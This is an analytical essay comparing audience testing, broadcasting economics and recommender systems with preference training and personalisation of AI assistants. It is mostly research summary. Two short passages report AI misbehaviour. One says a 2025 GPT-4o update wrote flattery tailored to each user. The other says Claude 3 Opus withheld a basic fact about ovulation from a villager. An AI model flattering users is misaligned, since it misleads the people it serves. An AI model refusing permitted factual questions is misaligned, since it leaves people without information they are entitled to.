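*Fatal Attraction* is the standard example of choosing an ending by its test score. In the original ending, Alex, who has had a brief affair with a married man, kills herself and frames him for murder. Test audiences wanted to see her punished, so the production spent three more weeks shooting an ending in which the man's wife kills her. Goetz says the score rose by 25 points. GamesRadar+ reports that Glenn Close, who played Alex and opposed the change, later called the first ending "a gorgeous piece of film noir".

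Viewers had liked the first version. As Goetz remembers it, six people in the focus group rated it excellent, ten very good and four good, but most would only "probably" recommend it. The studio replaced an ending that people quite liked with one that made them cheer. The change may have made the film worse as art, but it didn't make it more inoffensive.

The executives behind *The Bonfire of the Vanities*, based on Tom Wolfe's novel about class and race in New York, held its first public preview in San Diego. According to Julie Salamon's book about the production, quoted by Den of Geek, they wanted an audience close to "their idea of middle America" without a long flight from Los Angeles. The director, Brian De Palma, saw a crowd full of blond hair and golf slacks and knew he was in trouble before the film began. The scores were passable but well below what Warner Bros. wanted, and re-editing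 began. The executives had picked the audience to match a stereotype, and even a careful count of its answers could not correct for that choice. But the film also had other problems. Steven Spielberg, who had liked an earlier cut, said he felt the audience recoil and had the same reaction.

### The case for and against testing films

Goetz argues that a film is a costly group effort made for an audience. When the director Ang Lee told him that Picasso never tested his paintings, Goetz replied that a painter can hide a failure in a closet, but a studio has handed the director $100 million or more. He says filmmakers should listen to viewers without necessarily doing what they ask. For example, viewers may dislike an ending because the first act set it up badly.

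Goetz also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. He says that if one driver honks at you, that driver is the problem, but if five do, you probably are. This argument works well for faults, because when many viewers separately lose track of a plot, their reactions point to the same flaw and individual lapses of attention cancel out. It works less well for tastes, because a shared preference for a happy ending doesn't show that a sad one is a mistake.

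The critic Roger Ebert objected that studio executives use previews to impose their own views on directors. Goetz's advice to listen without obeying works only if the director can refuse. Penny Marshall was able to keep the bittersweet ending of *Big* even though test audiences wanted the heroine to become a child too. David Fincher, a first-time director on *Alien 3*, lacked that power, and Fox executives re-edited the film without his knowledge.

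Other critics object to the goal of broad appeal. Tim Coleman, writing for GamesRadar+, wants more films that divide audiences and argues that testing can marginalize minorities further. He cites Desiree Akhavan, a bisexual director of Iranian descent who doesn't test her films. Goetz told Ferrari that the best version of a film is the one that appeals to the most people, so better data would not resolve his disagreement with Coleman. On the radio program On the Media, Rebecca Keegan, a film writer for the *Los Angeles Times*, called the testing pioneer Joseph Farrell good for the movie business but "not always perhaps good for movies". She thought testing suited broad comedies and blockbusters but not small, difficult films.

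Stories about individual films can't settle the argument, because studios almost never release the unaltered version alongside the new one. Goetz told Maytum that *Fatal Attraction* would have earned $50 million to $75 million worldwide with its first ending, instead of hundreds of millions. He told the Rutgers Foundation that it wouldn't have made half as much. Both figures are guesses that nobody can check. Changing an ending also doesn't reliably determine whether a film succeeds. Test audiences disliked the new ending of *The Break-Up* as much as the old one, and the film was a hit. *The Invasion* got a new action finale after poor tests and flopped. A fair trial would show the two cuts in comparable cities and compare ticket sales.

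### Television pilots

Networks test a pilot, the sample first episode of a proposed series, before deciding whether to order more. In January 1983, about 400 people recruited around Los Angeles watched the pilot of *The A-Team*, one of 35 NBC was choosing from that year, in a theater. Brooks, NBC's director of program research, described the process in *Getting It On* (1983). Many rejected pilots reach the public, unlike most films, so there is more to compare.

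Two of the most successful comedies in American television tested badly. In its report on the *Friends* pilot, NBC gave it 41 out of 100, called it "weak" and said that most viewers did not find it very entertaining, clever or original. The *Seinfeld* pilot was also rated "weak" in 1989, and NBC left the series off its fall schedule. Another NBC pilot from the same production company, starring Ann Jillian, tested better and got a full-season order, but the series lasted only 13 episodes.

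Hits that tested badly are weaker evidence against testing than they seem. TV Guide notes that a large majority of NBC's pilots were rated "weak". Suppose 70 of 100 pilots get that rating and 5 percent of them become hits, while 10 percent of the other 30 do. A pilot with a better rating is then twice as likely to become a hit, but more than half of the expected hits (3.5 of 6.5) still come from pilots rated weak. However, one veteran NBC executive remembered *Seinfeld* as weak even by the standard of NBC's pilots.

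A network scheduler who blogs as the Masked Scheduler (2016) claims that a pilot rejected in testing never succeeds, although many that test well fail too. *Seinfeld* and *Friends* both tested poorly and succeeded, so "never" is wrong, but the general pattern could be right. The scheduler adds that many poorly tested pilots do get on the air, because a network has slots to fill or an executive disagrees with the research. Their failures may not show that viewers' first reactions were correct, because a network that expects a series to fail may promote it less and give it a worse time slot.

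Networks hold the data that could answer this but have reasons to keep it private. In Broadcasting & Cable's *Inside TV's Secret Lab*, the head of CBS's testing center declined to give examples of hits that testing had improved. Jordan Levin, an executive who dropped pilot testing for a season, cited both high-scoring failures and low-scoring successes, according to TVWeek. Other executives told TVWeek that tests don't reliably predict ratings but are useful for what they reveal about a pilot's tone, characters and cast. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab*, one tester similarly described the job as showing "where the weakness is". As with films, testing seems more useful for finding faults than for predicting success.

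Predicting a hit from a pilot test is difficult partly because the test records reactions to one episode, while a hit depends on viewers coming back for years. Brooks (1991) advised testing a program in a form as close as possible to the finished product, because people respond only to what is in front of them. A pilot cannot test how viewers will respond to characters they have known for three seasons.

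### Advertisements that were and weren't tested

In *The long and the short of it*, Binet and Field compared advertising campaigns that had been tested on viewers before launch, which is called pre-testing, with campaigns that had not. They analyzed 996 campaigns for 700 brands from the databank of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a British trade body, and looked at how many in each group reported very large effects on sales. They made the same comparison for tracking, which means surveying the public once a campaign is running.

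| Length of campaign | Pre-tested minus untested | Tracked minus untracked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +10 points | −7 points |
| 1 year | −7 points | +9 points |
| 2 years or more | −10 points | +31 points |

Pre-tested campaigns did better in the short run but worse in the long run. An article drawn from the same research (Binet and Field, 2013) suggests that this is because traditional pre-tests measured whether an advertisement had persuaded viewers to buy, which favored campaigns that give people information about a product. Those campaigns sell quickly, but the effect fades. Campaigns that change how people feel about a brand are easier to remember and take more than six months to pay off.

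The comparison doesn't prove that testing caused the difference. Advertisers choose whether to test, and cautious companies may both test more and commission duller campaigns. The tracking column illustrates the problem. Surveying the public is unlikely to have raised the share of very successful campaigns by 31 points. More likely, companies that track also plan and pay for long campaigns. The databank also consists of entries for effectiveness awards, so it contains few failed campaigns, whether tested or not.

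A column for WARC, a marketing information service, examined 124 newer cases where it was known for certain whether the advertiser had pre-tested. Profits grew very strongly in 21 percent of the untested campaigns and 13 percent of the tested ones. If the groups were equally large, about 13 untested campaigns and eight tested ones had such growth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

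The pattern later reversed. Screenvoice's *Award-winning campaigns are more likely to use quantitative pre-testing* (2024) summarizes Field's analysis of campaigns from 1998 to 2022. Over that period, the proportion reporting very large gains in market share stayed between 30 and 33 percent among pre-tested campaigns but fell from 39 to 26 percent among untested ones. Emotional campaigns rose from 33 to 60 percent of the pre-tested group and from 42 to 53 percent of the untested group.

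Field (2024), in *Pre-testing Has Transformed Marketing Effectiveness*, credits the transformation to a new kind of test, pioneered in 2009, that measures viewers' emotional responses. He discloses that he helped validate it. Sheridan (2019), in *Selling Creative Research Short*, reports a similar result from the testing firm Ipsos, based on 102 advertisements. People's attitudes to the brand improved after advertisements that scored high on a test of long-term potential and worsened after those that scored low. Ipsos sells the test and also measured the outcome. Sheridan suggests that tested campaigns may have done worse in the IPA data because of how advertisers and agencies used the scores to develop their advertisements.

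Both the old and the new tests pooled the reactions of many viewers. If Field is right, the advertisements changed because researchers asked a different question. WARC's *Pre-testing* cites a Unilever study in which judging advertisements mainly by how well people remembered them risked rewarding "boring, ordinary and even unlikeable" campaigns. A dull result may therefore come from measuring the wrong thing rather than from averaging. However, the marketing researcher Rachel Kennedy told WARC that even some tests that identify the best and worst advertisements well struggle with those in the middle, where most of them fall.

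### Why few channels offer the same thing

Broadcasters learn what people like from audience research, but competition affects how they use it. The economist Peter Steiner published a model of this in 1952, when a few radio networks dominated American broadcasting. In his model, each listener wants one type of program and turns the radio off if it isn't available. Advertisers pay stations according to audience size, and stations that offer the same type of program split its audience equally.

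Suppose that 70 of 100 viewers want comedy, 20 want drama and 10 want documentaries. The first channel shows comedy and gets 70 viewers. The second can get half the comedy audience, 35, or the whole drama audience, 20, so it shows comedy too. So does the third, because a third of 70 is about 23. The fourth would get only 17.5 viewers from comedy, so it shows drama. The next three do better with comedy, and only the eighth channel can show documentaries without giving up a larger audience.

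With three channels, competition produces three comedies and leaves 30 viewers with nothing to watch, even though all three companies know exactly what the public wants and none of them is averaging viewers' tastes. A single owner of all three channels would gain nothing by competing with itself, so it would show one program of each type and reach all 100 viewers. Steiner's most surprising result was that a monopoly can offer more variety than competition.

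The result depends on viewers refusing to watch their second choice. Paul Klein, who had run audience research at NBC, argued in the early 1970s that people mostly decide to watch television first and then look for the *least objectionable program*. Suppose all 100 viewers would accept a quiz show when their favorite type isn't on. A monopolist could then reach everybody with one quiz show and save the cost of two other programs, even though the quiz is nobody's favorite. Competition helps because a rival that offered comedy would take 70 of the viewers.

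In Steiner's model, adding channels should eventually serve less common tastes. But a later model, in *Is Having More Channels Really Better*, lets broadcasters choose the quality of programs as well as their type, and finds that more competition may lead to worse programs and doesn't necessarily make viewers better off. Eizenberg and Waldfogel cite earlier research that found more radio stations than was efficient, some of them presumably duplicating one another.

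### One recipe or several

Food companies can sell several versions of a product on the same shelf. In the 1980s, the Campbell Soup Company hired Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who ran a food-testing business, to improve its Prego spaghetti sauce. Malcolm Gladwell's 2004 essay *The Ketchup Conundrum* tells the story. Moskowitz had 45 versions made and took them to four cities, where people ate eight to ten small bowls each and rated them from 1 to 100.

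Moskowitz looked for groups of people with similar ratings, rather than taking the usual next step of finding the sauce with the highest average rating. He found three groups, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra chunky. No supermarket sold an extra-chunky sauce at the time. Over the next decade, according to Gladwell, extra-chunky sauce earned Prego hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a talk the same year, Gladwell said that a single coffee meant to please everyone in the room would average about 60 out of 100, while a separate coffee for each of three or four groups would average 75 to 78. He described no experiment behind these numbers, so they are better read as an illustration of Moskowitz's idea than as a measurement.

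Suppose three equal groups each rate their own favorite sauce 80 and the other groups' favorites 48. Each favorite then averages 58.7 across everyone, so a middling sauce that all three groups rate 62 is the best choice if the company sells only one recipe. If it sold all three favorites instead, everyone could buy a sauce they rate 80.

Sorting people by their ratings can also create gains that aren't real. If people taste three identical sauces and their ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, assigning each person to the sauce they rated highest raises the average rating by about 8.5 points, although nobody has a real preference. Researchers can check for this by having the same people taste the sauces again and seeing whether they still prefer the one assigned to them. Prego's sales are better evidence than the ratings because shoppers had to keep buying the sauce,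 though advertising and novelty may have helped.

### From audiences to AI users

Preference training is more like choosing a film's ending by audience score than using a test screening to find faults. A film researcher can ask viewers what confused them, but a reward model is usually trained only on which of two answers a rater preferred. If one rater rejects a mortgage explanation because it omits a step and another rejects it because it is too long, both choices look the same in the data. OpenAI's expert testers reported a possible fault when they said an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

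Recruiting is different too. Film researchers leave out people who dislike the genre, because nobody expects a horror film to please everyone. A general-purpose assistant has no genre, so its developer can't exclude anyone on those grounds and has to combine tastes that a studio would serve with separate films. The timing of ratings may matter as much as who gives them. People who rate an answer right after reading it can't yet know whether the advice was any good, which puts them in a similar position to viewers in an old persuasion test.

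The biggest difference is that an assistant, unlike a film, can adapt to each person. A studio had to pick one ending for *Fatal Attraction*, but an assistant can explain mortgages differently to a beginner and a bookkeeper. In Steiner's terms, an assistant's developer is like a monopolist with unlimited channels, who has a strong incentive to offer every type of program.

Steiner's viewers choose their own channel, and Prego's customers can read "extra chunky" on the label, but someone who asks an assistant about mortgages usually sees one answer and may not know that a better one was available. If they accept it, as Klein's viewers accepted the quiz show, the developer gets little sign that they wanted something else.

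## What recommender systems show

A streaming service records which films each customer plays, skips or abandons. Its recommender system, the program that chooses what to show each person, uses those records to build a separate model of each customer. Older services had only a best-seller list, the same for every customer, so recommenders are a good test of what changes when a company stops serving one average user. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80 percent of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

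### Predicting taste from similar people

The classic method, *collaborative filtering*, needs no information about what a film contains. To recommend a film to Mara, a service lists how often each customer has played each film and compares Mara's list with everyone else's, often using the same cosine measure that researchers use to compare texts. It then finds the customers whose lists are most like hers and recommends the film they have played most.

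A later version, matrix factorization, summarizes each customer and each film in a short list of numbers. An algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce the recorded choices, and nobody decides what each number stands for. The system scores a film for a customer by multiplying each of the customer's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding the results. If Mara's numbers are (0.9, 0.2), a film with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.74 and a film with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27.

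Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, show that a best-seller list fits the same formula. Every customer's number is 1 and every film's number is its total plays, so the list ranks films the same way for every customer.

### Why thin data favor hits

Personal models still lean toward popular items, a tendency called *popularity bias*. Aridor and colleagues derive it from a recommender that makes the best possible use of limited evidence. Its score for a title is

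score = μ + w × η, where w = ασ² / (1 + ασ²)

Here μ is the title's general popularity, and η is a noisy signal of how much more this person likes it than other people do. α is the signal's precision, and σ² is how much people's tastes for a title vary. The weight w is close to 0 when the signal is poor and close to 1 when it is good.

Suppose σ² is 1. A hit has a popularity of 1, and nothing in Mara's history suggests she likes it more or less than most people do. An obscure film has a popularity of 0, but her history gives it a signal of 2. If the precision is 0.5, w is one third and the obscure film scores 0.67, so Mara sees the hit, which scores 1. If the precision is 4, w is 0.8 and the obscure film scores 1.6, so she sees it instead.

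In this model, the signal is weaker for obscure titles because fewer people have played them. It would also be weaker for a new subscriber, who has played few titles. When the recommender has little information about someone, the best guess is close to the average, so making that guess is not an error. But the guess is wrong more often for people with unusual tastes, and if the service never shows Mara the obscure film, it gets no data on whether she would have liked it.

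### More variety for each person, less for everyone

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) asked how this bias affects a whole market. They began with two products and assumed that 70 percent of customers would buy the same one without a recommendation. A recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more, and customers follow its suggestion half the time. If the favorite takes an early lead and keeps it, its share settles at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 85 percent. In about 27 percent of cases, the other product takes the lasting lead, and the favorite's share settles at 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

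They then simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. Customers preferred products close to their own tastes but at first had heard of only about six. A recommendation made them permanently aware of a product and briefly more likely to buy it. They tested two recommenders, a standard collaborative filter and one that marked down products that were popular with everybody. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a single product gets all the sales.

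| Average over 1,000 simulations | No recommendations | Standard filter | Filter that marks down popular products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of sales (Gini) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each person had heard of | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each person bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the second filter, each person bought a wider range of products, but overall sales became more concentrated because similar people discovered the same new products. Customers can therefore be right that recommendations have broadened their tastes even as the market narrows. The standard filter reduced variety in both individual purchases and overall sales, although people had heard of more products.

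The result depends on what the recommender replaces. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave simulated customers a list of the five best-selling products instead of personalized recommendations, concentration reached 0.85, higher than with either filter. Personalization made the customers more alike than choosing without help did, but less alike than a shared list did.

### Learning from choices the system influenced

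A recommender changes what people choose, and its developers then train it on those choices. Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users and ten new items per round. Each round, every user picked one item, weighing their own taste against the item's position in the list. They compared a popularity list and three kinds of personalized recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that had access to everyone's true tastes.

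The researchers measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same items, so they subtracted the overlap that the ideal system produced.

A recommender trained only once made users slightly too alike, but they then drifted back. Retraining it every round on choices it had already influenced kept increasing the excess similarity without a matching gain in satisfaction. The popularity list made randomly paired users most alike, but the personalized systems also made them more alike than their tastes justified. The users worst off compared with the ideal were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbor's.

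Recommendations failed to raise satisfaction partly because of how the simulation was designed. Its users already knew, on average, 98 percent of what an item was worth to them, so recommendations could add little. Real customers facing thousands of unfamiliar films have more to gain. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also found that reweighting the training data to account for the system's own influence could both raise satisfaction and reduce similarity.

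### People with unusual tastes

Tests on real ratings confirm that popularity bias affects some people much more than others. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) divided the users of a film dataset by their interest in popular films. Many algorithms recommended popular films to almost everyone, including people who mostly watched obscure ones. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that even the third of users who most liked popular films got a mix that matched their tastes poorly, while the third who liked them least got none of the obscure films they preferred.

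Such people are fairly common. In a similar study of readers, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), unpopular books made up at least a fifth of the reading history of about 83 percent of users. Readers with niche or varied tastes got less accurate recommendations. Those with the longest histories tended to have varied tastes, so the people who supplied the most data often got less accurate recommendations. These studies ran algorithms on stored ratings, so they don't show how people would have responded to the recommendations.

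A recommender can also misrepresent a person's tastes even when it has plenty of data on them. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagines a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. The service wants to recommend ten films that give the best chance of including the one the viewer plays next. Suppose there are 100 unwatched films in each genre, all equally likely within their genre. Each romance then has a 0.7 percent chance of being next, and each action film has a 0.3 percent chance. Ten romances give a 7 percent chance of success, while seven romances and three action films give only 5.8 percent, so the most accurate list contains no action films.

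The same thing happens when preference training turns a 60/40 split among raters into an assistant that nearly always gives the majority's answer. In the recommender's case, the majority and the minority are both one viewer's tastes. The service treats the viewer as liking only romance, even though its record of what they like is accurate.

Steck calls a list *calibrated* if it reflects a person's interests in their actual proportions, so this viewer would see seven romances and three action films. Calibration looks harmful when a developer measures only accuracy, but customers may respond well to it. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the mix of content on Spotify's home page to the listener's context. The method improved engagement, particularly with types of content the page had been underrepresenting,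 such as podcasts.

### What happens on real services

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of variety in listening. It covers more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. The researchers placed songs that often appear in the same playlists close together in an embedding, and measured how widely each person's listening was spread across it. The vast majority of users listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when Spotify's playlists and radio chose it for them. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also moved away from those playlists.

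Listeners with broader tastes were also more likely to stay subscribed and to start paying. Among the least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above the overall average for those with the narrowest tastes and 5 points above it for those with the broadest. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the broadest tastes were 35 points more likely than those with the narrowest to become paying subscribers.

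Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow anyone's taste or that variety keeps people subscribed. People may use automatic playlists when they want more of the same and search for music themselves when they want something new, and enthusiasts may both listen widely and keep paying. The category of music chosen by Spotify also includes playlists compiled by its editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that editors and algorithms can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the listener. It also found that French radio stations repeated songs more than streaming listeners did but often played more music by less popular artists, so a single program for everybody need not consist of hits if an editor chooses it.

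Netflix has run the strongest test of cause and effect. Between February and April 2025, Aridor and colleagues, who all worked there, followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. None was designed to promote less popular titles.

The improved recommender spread viewing more evenly across titles. Concentration, measured as the chance that two random picks are of the same title, fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. The most popular 5 percent of titles lost share, almost all of it to the next 45 percent, so the less popular half of the catalog hardly gained. Subscribers also played 1.2 percent more distinct titles each. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, individual variety sometimes rose while collective variety fell, but here both rose.

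A companion study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), suggests why older systems behaved differently. It estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender, using a model of viewing choices fitted to data from two million American subscribers.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
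| Basic matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Moving from a popularity list to basic matrix factorization would recover two thirds of the lost engagement but undo only about an eighth of the extra concentration. Early personalization may therefore have pleased people much more without making their viewing much less alike. These are model estimates, and the researchers did not tune the matrix factorization as a real service would, but the results fit the thin-data explanation. Better systems need less evidence to identify a taste, so they reach people with fairly common tastes first and people with rare ones last, if at all.

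### What people play and what they want

A recommender can predict exactly what someone will play next and still serve them badly, because people don't always choose what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

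In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's wishes count as what the person really wants. After each item, such as a post or a video, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the person moves on to the next item without thinking. If an item is worth v while the person still wants more and nothing afterward, and the time it takes is always worth 1, the averages for a session are

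items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − items viewed

The first term in the top line is the number of items the person wants, and the second is the number they view after they would prefer to stop. The table shows some results when v is 2.

| Platform | q | p | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
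| More compelling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| More compelling still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 14 | −4 |

The second and third platforms both lengthen sessions from six items to nine. A test that measures only engagement would rate them equally, although one makes people considerably better off and the other makes them worse off. On the fourth platform, the user's reflective side anticipates a net loss and doesn't open the app, so engagement climbs for a while and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues get these results while assuming that the company wants only to make its users happy but mistakes their behavior for their preferences. More detailed personalization would not correct that mistake, and could make it worse by finding out which items hook each person.

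The Netflix experiment allows a rough comparison between engagement and stated preference, because the service asks some viewers for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The improved recommender increased plays by 0.62 percent and thumbs-up ratings by 0.57 percent. But viewers also tried 1.2 percent more titles, and the share of titles that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. The share of thumbs-down ratings did not change significantly.

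Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra titles were marginal ones that people would not otherwise have watched. In their model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal, and all the additional viewing comes from people who, without that bonus, would slightly prefer not to watch. If the bonus represents time saved on searching, as the researchers intend, these viewers may still be better off. If it is only a nudge, they end up slightly worse off. Thumbs ratings can't settle which it is, because people give them soon after watching and are rating the title, not whether they spent the evening well.

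### Choosing films and writing answers

Recommender systems offer better evidence on homogenization than on the other two faults that critics find in AI assistants. Personalization reduces homogenization for people with fairly common tastes, but much of it remains for people with rare tastes or short histories. Personalization also risks caricaturing people by reducing them to their most frequent choice or strongest impulse, which resembles targeted condescension.

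Developers of assistants may find it harder than Netflix does to learn individual tastes. Thousands of people watch the same film, so Netflix can see who else liked it. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so its developer has to work out which features people liked, such as brevity or technical detail. When a developer has only a few ratings from each person, as in the PRISM study, the thin-data formula would predict a result close to the average. That may be why participants only slightly preferred the models tuned to them.

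On the other hand, people tell an assistant what they want, which can make up for a missing user history. Someone opening Netflix usually hasn't typed anything, but a bookkeeper who asks an assistant why early mortgage payments barely reduce the debt has already revealed a good deal.

Calibration is also harder to apply to a single answer. Netflix can divide a page of recommendations between romance and action and let the viewer choose. If a user wants direct answers 70 percent of the time and caveats the other 30 percent, an answer that is 70 percent direct may not suit the user in either case. The assistant has to work out which kind of answer the user wants now, or offer both.

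The comparison between recommender systems and AI assistants is weakest in the range of available options. A determined viewer can search for an obscure film that nobody recommends, but there is no catalog of the answers an assistant didn't write. If people also write with the assistant's help, its habits can spread into the training data of later models, whereas a recommender changes the supply of films only indirectly, by influencing what studios decide to make.

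Kleinberg and colleagues note that a platform has far finer control than a host serving chips, because it can choose from so much content that it is as if it were engineering the chips to be eaten. A language model comes closer to actual engineering because it generates the content itself. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, wrote new flattery to fit whatever each user had just said.

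## Ways of designing for actual people, and what they cost

An assistant can adapt to a person in more ways than a streaming service can, because it writes a new answer each time. Gârbacea argues that developers should use that ability and train models on individual preferences instead of pooled ones. Developers' options range from a separate reward model for each group of users to a menu of personalities. Most of these options help some people, but several make an assistant more likely to tell users what they already believe.

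### The argument for personal models

Gârbacea assumes that many disagreements between raters are legitimate. What counts as a good answer depends on the task, the reader's expertise, culture and values, and whether the reader is browsing or about to make a serious decision. Good evidence supports this, although some recorded disagreement is noise.

The next premise is that nobody can combine such preferences neutrally. Gârbacea cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can always meet four reasonable conditions at once: it should produce a consistent order, respect any preference that everyone shares, give no single person the power to decide everything, and rank two options without regard to what people think of a third. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly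 to reward models, which fit numerical scores to choices, and uses it only as motivation. The theorem does support the claim that pooling preferences involves a choice of values, but personalization involves one too, since somebody has to decide which behaviors may vary between users.

The theorem also doesn't show that a combined result serves people badly. For that, Gârbacea assumes that a single reward model is "suboptimal for nearly everyone". This is true in a weak sense, because almost anyone could imagine a slightly better answer. How much people lose depends on how far apart their preferences are and how much deviation they tolerate.

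The final premise is that developers can fit models to individuals affordably and safely. Gârbacea concludes that, if so, personalization is "a genuine Pareto improvement", one that helps some people and harms nobody. It would make service much better for users with minority tastes without making it worse for the majority.

Gârbacea answers six objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that current assistants are good enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried an assistant fitted to them, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are fair, but they show only that a large benefit is possible. When participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues compared the two, they chose the individually tuned model only slightly more often than the pooled one.

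Gârbacea largely answers the concern about computing power by pointing to S-LoRA, a system that runs thousands of small add-on modules, potentially one per user, on a single graphics processor. The concern about data is harder to dismiss. Gârbacea cites methods that learn from a few examples, but responds to the objection that preferences are unstable by calling for more sophisticated models that separate lasting tastes from passing ones. Such models would probably need more data from each person.

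Some researchers would rather improve reasoning and accuracy first. Gârbacea answers that add-on modules take little away from that work, and that a better-fitted explanation improves performance for someone who can't follow the original one. This answer seems right.

The reply about manipulation is weaker. A system with a detailed profile of someone could pick the argument or emotional appeal most likely to work on them, and gradually shift their preferences toward whatever is profitable. Gârbacea accepts this but adds that giving everyone the majority's assistant is manipulation too, "operating through homogenization". That stretches the word, because a bookkeeper who gets a beginner's explanation is badly served, but nobody has used knowledge of her weaknesses against her.

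The remaining objection is that personalization destroys shared standards, because auditors can't check billions of different assistants and users can't expect equal treatment. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length, format and level of expertise could vary freely. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users would require safeguards. Facts, safety information and protection of other people would stay the same for everyone. The division is sensible, but the categories overlap. When Claude 3 Opus declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation occurs, it adjusted to his supposed level of expertise by withholding a fact.

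### Models for individuals and groups

A developer fitting a model to one person has to decide whose data to use. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between a pooled model, which is wrong about people who differ from the average, and an individual model, which is unreliable because each person supplies so little data.

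Suppose people's preferred answer lengths vary with a standard deviation of 100 words, and a single rating estimates one person's preference with a typical error of 300 words. An assistant that gives everyone the average length typically misses by 100 words. One fitted to an individual misses by 300/√n words after n ratings, which is 150 words after four ratings, 100 after nine and 60 after 25. If the developer could sort everyone into the right group, and preferences within each group had a standard deviation of only 60 words, group models would be more accurate than individual ones until each person had supplied 25 ratings.

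Park and colleagues also analyze a way to share data across people without sorting them into fixed groups. Everyone's ratings help determine which features of an answer matter, and each person's own ratings set only the weights on those features, much as in the matrix factorization used by recommender systems.

*Variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a person's preferences from a few of their choices. A network called an encoder turns those choices into a short list of numbers, with a range of uncertainty around each. The reward model uses this list and the request to score an answer, so the same mortgage explanation can score high for a beginner and low for a bookkeeper. Training favors lists that predict the person's choices and penalizes lists that differ greatly from a standard starting point, so someone who has revealed little is treated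 as roughly average.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, changed the reinforcement learning stage instead. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a request, and training reinforces those with a positive advantage:

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation from the handful of answers it is comparing. The new version, P-GRPO, takes them from all earlier answers for the same group of users. Suppose answers for bookkeepers have averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and four new ones score 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32. GRPO gives the best one an advantage of 1.4, although it is hardly better than usual, while P-GRPO gives it 0.2. If all four new answers score 0.50, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero because they are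 tied, while P-GRPO gives each 2.

The researchers tested these methods on a dataset of about 6,000 film viewers. For each viewer, a small Qwen model had to pick which film on a list the viewer watched next.

| Method | Correct picks | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with separate averages for each group in a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
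| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant. The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned viewers to groups at random, so it depended on groups that reflected real differences in taste.

### Whether the majority pays

Gârbacea supports the claim of a Pareto improvement with gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a personalization benchmark. Those gains are averages, which could hide losses for some groups. In the film results, for example, variational preference learning raised the average by 3.4 points while nearly doubling the gap between groups. It may not have hurt anyone, since the gap would widen just as much if the best-served group gained 11 points and the worst-served group stayed the same. But the people doing worst under the pooled method did not necessarily gain.

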